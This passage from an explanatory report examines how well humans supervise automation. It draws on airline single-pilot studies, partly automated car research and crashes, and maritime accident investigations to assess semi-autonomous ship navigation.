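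The lone pilot also could not leave the seat for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than saying the proposal is dangerous. They could not judge how well the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. But the manufacturers want to remove an existing safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide the evidence.

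### What has happened since

EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, EASA said that more research and new technology were needed, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants first, including systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic backups. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that the international pilots' federation said the findings vindicated its safety concerns. Pilots' unions and manufacturers also have a financial interest in the decision, because it affects jobs and aircraft sales.

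The agency is still interested in cockpit automation. In September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. These requirements could eventually help manufacturers prove that their systems work, but they do not permit a pilot to fly an airliner alone.

The same month, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar jets certified under different rules. Both groups were flown by one pilot, so the figure does not compare one pilot with two. It fits the idea that a lone operator needs equipment designed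 for one, but the FAA also found poor training and falsified records, which may explain some of the difference.

### What carries over to ships

The findings on attention and skill probably apply at sea, since they concern people who have little to do while a machine works reliably. The safety record is harder to apply to ships, because airlines back up their automation with safeguards that most ships lack.

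An airliner has two qualified pilots, trained to check each other. A ship's look-out usually isn't qualified to judge whether the software has chosen a safe course, and by day the officer may be alone. In that respect, an ordinary watch on a semi-autonomous vessel already resembles cruising with only one pilot on duty, which EASA has not accepted for airliners.

Airline pilots typically return to a simulator every six months, where examiners test them on failures they may never meet in service. A ship's officer renews a certificate every five years, usually by showing enough recent time at sea. If automation does most of the navigating during that time, it will be poor evidence that the officer can still navigate.

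Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart, and an automatic system warns the pilots if that fails. The Northwest pilots could ignore the radio for an hour partly because controllers were keeping other aircraft out of their way. Shore stations monitor ships in some busy waters, but in most places the officer must work out which ships are a danger and which should give way.

Ships have a large advantage over aircraft in the time available to respond. The crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. A ship at 15 knots would travel 1.1 nautical miles in that time. Unlike an aircraft, a ship can also slow down or stop in most situations. ABB would give an officer returning to an unattended bridge 45 minutes, which is ten minutes more than the longest sleep inertia in the European study. Waking the supervisor may therefore be easier to manage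 on the open ocean than in the air.

The extra time disappears if the system detects trouble late, and it is little use to a supervisor who is awake but not paying attention. The pilots of Northwest 188 went more than an hour without noticing that they had lost radio contact.

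## What do partly automated cars show about drivers who only supervise?

Car drivers supervise automation with far less training than airline pilots, and often with nobody beside them to notice what they miss. Because there are millions of these drivers, researchers and regulators have detailed records of how they behave and crash.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated cars into levels. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when needed, whether or not the car gives a warning. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over, which it should do with some notice. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to supervise. An officer standing watch beside HiNAS Control is much like a Level 2 driver, while an officer on call for a periodically unattended bridge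 is closer to Level 3.

Nearly every system that private buyers can get is Level 2. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* named one exception in the US, Mercedes' Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that the authorities allowed only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

### Four weeks with partial automation

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The researchers came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Drivers could use the car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, when they liked. Cameras filmed the drivers, and analysts noted when they used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed or handled objects. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers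 split the drivers into three groups.

| Share of highway driving time spent on distractions | Weeks 1–2, driving unaided | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving unaided | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and ended up more distracted. This apparent growth in complacency rests on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours, so the 24.7% of that time they spent distracted amounts to about nine minutes. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS's summary of the study, states that all three groups were distracted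 more often with Pilot Assist than without it. But if the two periods are weighted by hours driven, group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it.

The evidence from group C is stronger because its drivers used the system for about 26 hours. They were distracted for about a third of that time, roughly twice the share when they drove without it. However, they did more highway driving than the other groups, and their training had stressed the system's benefits. They also chose when to switch it on, and may have done so on easy stretches where looking away seemed safe.

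Automating steering may matter more than automating speed. An earlier IIHS field study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more likely to take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving unaided, but not when using adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

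A car that steers itself well might prevent more crashes than its distracted driver causes, but later results did not support early evidence that Nissan's Level 2 system was preventing crashes. The early evidence came from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate (HLDI, 2019). CleanTechnica (2024) reported that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but that the Level 2 system brought no further reduction.

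Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, studied the crashes that partial automation ought to prevent, in which a car hits the vehicle ahead or leaves its lane. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer of these crashes than BMWs with only a system to stop them drifting out of lane. Nissans with partial automation had fewer on highways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use it. Something else about the cars or their owners therefore probably explains the difference.

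These records do not show whether the system was on when a car crashed, AutoInformed noted, so a modest benefit or harm could go undetected. They give no good reason to call partial automation a safety device. IIHS president David Harkey compared it to "power windows or heated seats" in a statement from IIHS (2024). As with airliners, the clearest benefit comes from devices that catch the mistakes of a person who is driving.

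### The Autopilot investigations

Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 system. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which it might have been on. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the regulator set aside about half of them, mostly because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. That left 467:

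- In 211, the Tesla hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road.

The 211 frontal crashes included 13 fatal ones, which killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) examines 109 of the frontal crashes and estimates that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

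These figures are strong evidence that many of the drivers who crashed were not watching. They do not show how often supervision fails, because drivers who looked up in time do not appear in crash records. NHTSA also lacked a reliable crash rate, because Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

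Drivers also sometimes switched off the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough shut it off, but the cruise control kept the car moving. In a subset of 55 such crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering shut off. These drivers may have thought the car was still steering. A ship's officer who switches off track control without noticing would also believe it was still on, but would usually have more time to discover the mistake.

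In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that strengthened the warnings and controls. The following April, after updated cars had also crashed, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Part of the update worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse that part. About 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that does not show that their drivers pay more attention.

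The regulator has since turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also Level 2. AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the regulator stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million cars. In nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions, the software failed to alert the driver quickly. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

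A separate investigation concerns 62 complaints about cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reported that many drivers in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. That accurately describes Level 2, but it leaves the driver to notice faults the software misses. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deadly crashes to the record, though redactions in the federal files limit what outsiders can learn from them.

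### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car with a professional operator at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Lack of pay and training may therefore not fully explain why ordinary drivers supervise carelessly. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

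The car was on its second lap of a fixed test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. At 9:58 p.m. a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was a little over 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph, but it never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

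The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or slow down before hitting her. It called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and ruled out fatigue and inexperience as factors. It also blamed Uber for failing to manage the risk. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and had designed its software not to brake hard when a crash was imminent, so emergency braking depended entirely on the operator. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available again during automated driving.

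This meets Moray and Inagaki's strict test for complacency, because it is clear how often the operator should have been checking, though one might call it plain distraction, since people also look at phones in cars with no automation. The operator needed to watch constantly because the software was a prototype that Uber knew would fail, and the car was on a public road at night.

### Making the driver watch

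Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. In a second study that IIHS described, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed a reminder. If the driver ignored it, the warnings got louder and brighter, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

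The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these warnings, they had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. Only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond. They also spent more time looking away from the road, or with both hands off the wheel, in the seconds around each reminder.

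The reminders changed what drivers did, but drivers learned to nudge the wheel rather than to pay attention. A ship's bridge watch alarm has the same weakness and requires a response much less often.

A camera comes closer to measuring attention, because it can record where someone is looking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that a driver's gaze strongly predicts a slow response. They describe gaze signals as ready for use in their text, but in a table they rate the evidence as still emerging and warn that poor light or an obstructed view can defeat the camera. On a ship, such a camera would have to work on a dark bridge with an officer who walks around.

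A camera also cannot detect whether a person understands what they see, and it helps only if looking away triggers a response. The camera pointed at the operator of Uber's car recorded the long glances at the phone but did not stop them. Motor1 reported that IIHS rated nearly all of 14 carmakers poor for driver monitoring. The Tesla drivers had adapted to a steering-wheel sensor, so their results do not show whether people would learn to pass a camera's checks by glancing up at the right intervals.

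### How long does a takeover take?

Level 3 cars depend on a successful handover to the driver, even though they do not require constant attention. Researchers use the term "takeover time" for the interval between the car's request and the driver's first steering or braking. They also use it when the driver has to respond to a hazard without a request.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

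Holding a phone or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, while a task that occupied only the eyes, such as watching a mounted screen, added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that practice helps, but also that experiments with repeated trials make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. In a few studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster when the request to take over included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual.

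Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which the effects multiply. It predicts that a driver looking at a mounted screen on an empty road will take 2.15 seconds to respond to an urgent request from the car. Using a handheld device instead multiplies this time by 1.26, and nearby traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so the two together raise it to about 3.2 seconds. A less urgent request has a larger effect than either, raising the time from 2.15 to 3.43 seconds on its own.

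Urgency matters so much because drivers usually use the time they have. If they have a few seconds, they check the mirrors and adjust their position before they steer, but if they have no time, they grab the wheel and may brake or swerve too hard. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and Zhang and colleagues advise against treating it as a goal in itself. They recommend giving drivers more warning, for instance with longer-range sensors.

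Averages also don't show the slow responses that cause crashes. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If the times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 100 would need more than seven seconds. Many experiments give seven seconds' notice, so that driver would reach the hazard before starting to steer. Published averages also leave out people who never respond.

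Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the recommended notice was about six seconds longer than the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This is a rough guide because the experiments used different hazards and definitions of success. More notice helps only up to a point, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Officers on call for an unattended bridge might likewise start to answer slowly if most calls were about ships that would have passed safely anyway.

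These averages provide little information about tired supervisors. Passive fatigue slowed drivers in the simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because researchers often had not recorded them. In a handful of studies, people whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than people who had stayed alert. The delay is probably longer for drivers who are actually asleep, because closing one's eyes in a simulator is only a mild version of sleep.

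### Cars with no supervisor

If people supervise so badly, it might be safer to do without them. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, driverless taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars met safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published peer-reviewed comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The company's own researchers did much of this work. The results are evidence that good software can be safer than an ordinary driver, but they do not include a comparison with people who only supervise. Researchers would have to compare the same software on the same roads, with and without a bored supervisor, to learn whether the supervisor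 makes the car safer or more dangerous.

Even a poor supervisor should reduce crashes if nothing else changes. Suppose the software makes a mistake once in 100,000 miles that will cause a crash unless someone catches it. A supervisor who catches nine in ten of these mistakes reduces crashes to one in a million miles, and one who catches only half reduces them to one in 200,000. A supervisor can make things worse only by causing new mistakes, such as switching off the steering by accident, or by giving designers a reason to leave out other safeguards, as Uber did with emergency braking.

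Driverless cars still make mistakes that a person on board might have caught. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations involving school buses, CBT News reported. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem.

### From the road to the bridge

Drivers' takeover times mean little at sea, because a driver has seconds to respond and an officer usually has minutes. Most of an officer's response time goes on working out what the other ships are doing, and very little on moving a hand to the controls. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. Like drivers, officers probably respond sooner if the alarm has a sound or they have practised, and later if they are absorbed in something else.

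Having more time may also encourage people to look away for longer. Among the Volvo drivers in group C, distractions while using Pilot Assist lasted about 18 seconds on average. The second mate of the *Hafnia Nile* was behind a curtain for about 21 minutes. An officer who feels free to spend 20 minutes on a report loses the extra time to react that a slow ship provides.

Officers are also trained and licensed, and their employers can discipline them, whereas the Volvo drivers had a 90-minute introduction. That should make officers better supervisors, though the Uber operator knew the system and was at work. Officers supervise for much longer than the Volvo drivers, whose average trip included only 13 minutes of highway driving.

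The biggest difference between cars and ships is the amount of evidence. NHTSA could look for patterns in hundreds of crashes because Tesla had sold two million cars with Autopilot, whereas Avikus had supplied just over 100 units to large commercial ships by early 2026. If one conventional ship in 50 had a serious accident each year, 100 ships would have an average of ten in five years. If 100 ships with the new system had only five, automation would seem to have halved the risk, but there is about a 7% chance of five or fewer accidents even if the system makes no difference. Accident counts alone will therefore take years to show whether supervised navigation is safer. Until then, the evidence has to come from simulators and investigations of individual accidents.

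## What do accidents at sea show about people and bridge automation?

Investigators can often reconstruct a watch minute by minute, because many ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores radar pictures, alarms and the voices on the bridge. Their reports show how an error began and why nobody caught it in time. Most of the accidents below involved only an autopilot, electronic navigation displays and alarms, so they are better evidence about how officers monitor equipment than about software that steers around other ships.

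### The *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. Its autopilot used positions from a GPS receiver to keep the ship on a planned track. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose (NTSB, 1997). Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed. The autopilot could no longer correct for wind and current.

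Over the next 33 hours the ship drifted west of its track at an average of about half a knot. At about 2225 on 10 June it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought the ship was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver gave a warning when it lost the satellites, according to NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It chirped like a wristwatch for one second and then showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

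The autopilot had a much louder alarm, but the same fault made it useless. The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning, from its heading and speed, and the alarm sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres away from that estimate. Once the GPS receiver was using dead reckoning too, the two positions matched. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but a different company made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that mark. The company had expected a receiver without satellites to send blank data.

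The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, using only the GPS receiver. Plotting more often would not have helped, because the autopilot was following the track using the same false positions. The bridge also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated position from radio stations on land and showed the ship's true position after the grounding. The chief officer testified to comparing the two receivers at 1700 and 1800 and finding their positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap should have been about 14 miles by 1700, so this testimony is hard to reconcile with the grounding.

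At about 1845 the chief officer saw a radar echo where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes should have been, but glare on the water hid the buoy itself. The echo probably came from another buoy, 15 miles from the right one, but the chief officer told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 2000. The look-outs reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers not normally visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. When the master asked about the next buoy, the second officer claimed to have seen it. The officer's later explanation was "checked the GPS and was on track". This is an unusually clear case of automation bias. Tiredness is a poor explanation, because the second officer had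 slept for about seven hours after the previous watch and napped for two more before this one.

Equipment already on the bridge could have revealed the error. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. When the master switched on the other radar at a range of 12 miles, minutes before the grounding, Nantucket appeared less than 10 miles away. The depth alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. In the hour before the grounding, the ship crossed shoals shallow enough in places to trigger the alarm at its normal setting.

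The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the equipment's design, and the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested automating the supervision as the next step.

### Alarms that were off

The equipment on the *Scot Carrier* gave correct information, but the officer was not using it. On 13 December 2021, the 90-metre cargo ship was on autopilot in a traffic separation scheme between Sweden and the Danish island of Bornholm. It was travelling at about 12 knots and catching up with the *Karin Høj*, a 55-metre barge with two people on board, which was travelling at about 5.5 knots. The second officer, alone on watch, had drunk several beers before going on duty and used a tablet almost constantly for over two hours, mostly to video-chat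 with strangers. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the general cargo vessel* (2023) describes the officer turning on the bridge lights to show someone the surroundings.

At 0303 the *Scot Carrier*'s AIS registered the barge as a dangerous target, although the two vessels were due to pass 0.88 nautical miles apart. At 0321 the ship reached a planned turning point, and the second officer turned it 50 degrees to the right without checking for traffic. The barge was on that side, 0.82 miles away. Two minutes later, the vessels were on course to collide or nearly collide in about four minutes. The second officer noticed a light 50 seconds before the collision. The barge capsized and both of its crew died.

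A collision alarm after the turn would have given the officer time to act, because the *Scot Carrier* could turn 20 degrees in 20 seconds with full rudder. But its officers routinely disabled the radar and AIS alarms, and the ECDIS alarm for dangers ahead, because they sounded so often. The watch alarm was also off. Neither vessel had posted a look-out, and MAIB could not establish what the barge's crew had done.

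More rules would probably not have helped. The master's standing orders already required the watch alarm and banned permanently switching off the ECDIS alarms, and the managers banned phones and similar devices on watch. The ship's log recorded a look-out who was not there. Lloyd's Register had found nothing seriously wrong in an audit less than three months earlier.

The Dutch cargo ship *Priscilla* ran aground in July 2018 for similar reasons. The officer, alone on watch at night, was watching videos on a phone and did not notice for about two hours that the ship was drifting off its route. The officer then chose a course back that led straight towards the Pentland Skerries, a group of rocks off northern Scotland. Shore authorities radioed two warnings, but the officer did not do enough to avoid the rocks. Nobody had set the electronic navigation system to warn of dangers ahead. A warning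 might have exposed the mistake as soon as the ship was on its new course.

The *Priscilla*'s officer may simply have been distracted and then chosen a bad course in a hurry. Automation bias is another possible explanation, as it is for the grounding of the *Lauren Hansen*, on which Australian investigators reported in 2018. The *Royal Majesty* is a clearer case of automation bias, because its second officer trusted the GPS over several reports from people looking out of the window.

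On 24 October 2023, in daylight and good visibility, the *Scot Explorer* was five miles behind the gas carrier *Happy Falcon*, following it down the Danish coast. The *Happy Falcon* had an engine fault and stopped at 1018, without showing the required signals or warning other ships. At 12 knots, the *Scot Explorer* needed 25 minutes to cover the distance. Its master, who was alone on the bridge and doing other work, twice adjusted the autopilot slightly without noticing that the ship ahead had stopped.

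At 1042 a crew member who had been working on deck ran to the bridge to raise the alarm. The *Happy Falcon* was about 200 metres away. The master started to turn with the autopilot, which used less rudder than hand steering would have, and the ships collided within seconds. Nobody was hurt. MAIB's *Collision between general cargo vessel Scot Explorer and gas carrier Happy Falcon* (2024) found that both ECDIS units were in silent mode. The *Happy Falcon* was visible on both radars, but nobody had selected it for tracking, so neither radar was calculating how close the ships would pass.

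The same company managed the *Scot Carrier* and the *Scot Explorer*, and MAIB had published its findings on the first collision a month before the second.

Officers have a reason to silence alarms. The chief inspectors behind the British and Danish study of ECDIS blamed its many false alarms on automatic warnings that were hard to use and too crude for pilotage waters, and added that many officers seemed to have a limited understanding of the equipment. But false alarms do not justify silencing every alarm on a coastal passage with a master alone on the bridge, as happened on the *Scot Explorer*.

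The three accidents since 2018 show that a shipowner who installs an alarm cannot assume the crew will use it. They therefore provide little evidence about how well alarms work when they are on.

### The *Solong*

On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* was sailing from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam, with its captain, Vladimir Motin, alone on watch. At 0947, travelling at about 16 knots, it hit the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber with a cargo of jet fuel. The collision caused an explosion and fire, and killed Mark Angelo Pernia, an able seaman at the *Solong*'s bow. The tanker had been visible on the *Solong*'s radar for 36 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Six years for captain after fatal collision*. The *Solong* would have covered more than nine miles in that time.

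MAIB stated in its interim report that neither ship had a dedicated look-out (Riviera). The tanker's operator, Crowley, replied that different watch rules apply at anchor and that the tanker had followed them (The Maritime Executive, *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*).

The most detailed findings about the captain's watch come from a criminal court. In February 2026 a jury convicted Motin of manslaughter by gross negligence, and the judge sentenced him to six years. Motin said in his defence that he had watched the tanker from three miles away and tried to switch to manual steering at about one mile, but had pressed the autopilot button by mistake. He said that when the ship did not respond, he thought the steering had failed.

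The judge did not believe this account, which would have made the *Solong* a case of confusion about which system was in control, like the Tesla crashes in which drivers accidentally switched off the steering. In a ruling on the facts in *R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker (2026) pointed out that stickers marked the top button for autopilot and the bottom one for manual steering, and that Motin had sailed with them for months. Motin had said nothing to his crew afterwards about a steering problem. He also had room to stop the ship when it was still half a mile away, but continued at full speed.

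The judge thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper look-out for about 47 minutes and had not noticed the tanker until impact or just before. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that time. Baker acknowledged that the expert witnesses were master mariners without expertise in behavioural science. Still, the *Solong* is much better evidence of a neglected look-out than of confusing controls.

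Motin also routinely sailed without a working watch alarm. In the sentencing remarks, Baker called him "a serious accident waiting to happen" but declined to find that the alarm would have prevented this one. That caution seems right, because Motin was on the bridge and denied having been asleep, and an officer talking to visitors can press a reset button without looking ahead.

### Watch alarms and missing look-outs

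A watch alarm is most useful when the officer is asleep or absent. In October 2017 the master of the Dutch cargo ship *Ruyter*, who had been drinking, left the bridge unattended, and the ship ran aground on Rathlin Island in Northern Ireland. The watch alarm could have alerted the chief officer that nobody was on the bridge, but it was off. MAIB found that leaving it off had become normal for the watchkeepers because nothing bad had happened.

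A watch alarm is less useful when an officer is present but inattentive. In February 2015 an officer who was alone on watch and had been drinking let the *Lysblink Seaways* run aground at full speed in western Scotland. The ship's watch alarm was off. The radar had a separate alarm that sounded every six minutes, but the officer could reset it without leaving the chair. An off-track alarm might have helped more, but it had been silenced.

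MAIB's count of 20 cases in 81 covers investigations completed since June 2009, when watch alarms first became mandatory. The investigations concerned collisions, groundings and contacts (a ship hitting something other than another ship or the seabed). The count combines cases of disabled watch alarms with cases of officers alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, so it is not the number of disabled alarms. It leaves out officers who were alone by day in good visibility, like the master of the *Scot Explorer*, unless their watch alarm was disabled.

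MAIB found several reasons for these lapses. Minimal crews put maintenance ahead of a night look-out, then falsified their records to avoid trouble with their company or the authorities. Officers saw the watch alarm as a nuisance, particularly when it was a separate unit that they had to reset by hand. Crews often kept its key or code on the bridge, where anyone could use it to switch the alarm off. On some ships the voyage data recorder did not record whether the alarm was on, so auditors could not check.

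An alarm that resets when the officer moves or uses the equipment would be less annoying but still a weak test of attention. The master of the *Scot Explorer* twice adjusted the autopilot while the ship was heading towards the *Happy Falcon*. If those adjustments had reset a watch alarm, it would have registered the master as alert.

Officers can also rely on alarms too much. *OOW asleep on watch!*, from the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, describes an officer who regularly slept on the bridge while alone on the 0400 to 0800 watch, relying on the navigational alarms. Several crew members saw this over a week. CHIRP suspected the officer was exhausted and contacted the state where the ship was registered, which began an investigation.

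This officer in effect ran a periodically unattended bridge without any of the safeguards ABB proposes for one. Tiredness probably made the officer want to sleep, and the alarms may have made it seem safe. If so, fatigue and complacency both contributed, and better rest might have reduced both. But this is a single report, and CHIRP inferred the officer's exhaustion.

### A collision with an uncrewed vessel

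On 19 September 2025, two vessels collided in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe, England. The *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre vessel carrying six people, was heading to a turbine to transfer personnel. The *X18*, an uncrewed vessel less than five metres long, was carrying out an underwater survey. The sky was clear and the sun was low. The *Iceni Legend* was damaged and took on water but returned to port unaided, and nobody was hurt. The *X18* sank and is still on the seabed.

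MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), published in September, gives no cause. By then, MAIB had finished investigating and was drafting its full report. The investigation considered the conditions that day, how well the vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the rules for autonomous and uncrewed vessels. Until the causes are known, the collision is not evidence for or against supervising a vessel from shore.

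### Do these accidents prove that people are poor monitors?

Andrew Moll, the UK's chief inspector of marine accidents, warned that people are poor at monitoring and cited four collisions. MarineLink's *The Challenges for Watchkeepers Continue* (2025) lists them: the *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Høj*, the *Scot Explorer* and *Happy Falcon*, the *Solong* and *Stena Immaculate*, and the *Verity* and *Polesie*. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) was still investigating the last two collisions.

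The loss of the *Verity* now looks like a poor example of a bridge automation problem. The small cargo ship sank within five minutes of colliding with the much larger *Polesie* in the German part of the North Sea in October 2023, and five of its seven crew died. According to The Maritime Executive's summary of MAIB's final report (*UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision Finds Vessels Did Not Follow Safety*, 2026), the officers on both ships were willing to pass too close to each other, then acted late and indecisively to avoid a collision. Shore traffic controllers also intervened too late. The main problem seems to have been poor decisions about a known danger, although MAIB could not fully explore the reasoning of the *Polesie*'s watchkeeper.

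The other three collisions involved officers who failed to notice a ship ahead. Moll's point that under-stimulated people find other things to do fits the *Scot Carrier* best. The master of the *Scot Explorer* and the second mate of the *Hafnia Nile*, who was writing reports behind a curtain, had too much other work. These cases call for different remedies, because extra tasks might help a bored officer but might cause a collision if the officer is already overloaded.

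Accident files also don't record how many watches ended safely. Twenty of 81 is about 25%, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether missing look-outs and disabled alarms make accidents more likely. If p is the share of accidents with one of these lapses and q is the share of all watches with one, then watches with a lapse are p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)] times as likely to end in an accident as other watches.

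| Share of all watches with a lapse (q) | Risk compared with other watches |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 times |
| 10% | 3.0 times |
| 25% | About the same |
| 40% | About half |

There are good reasons to think that a missing look-out is dangerous, but MAIB's count cannot show how dangerous. Researchers would struggle to measure q from ships' records. Anyone reading the *Scot Carrier*'s log, for example, would have counted it among the ships with a look-out at night. Even with a true figure for q, researchers would still have to compare similar ships in similar waters.

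MAIB does not investigate every accident, either. According to Riviera, it received 1,631 reports of accidents of all kinds in 2024, including those on fishing boats. The 81 investigations span more than 14 years, so they cover only a small share of accidents, probably including the more serious or instructive ones.

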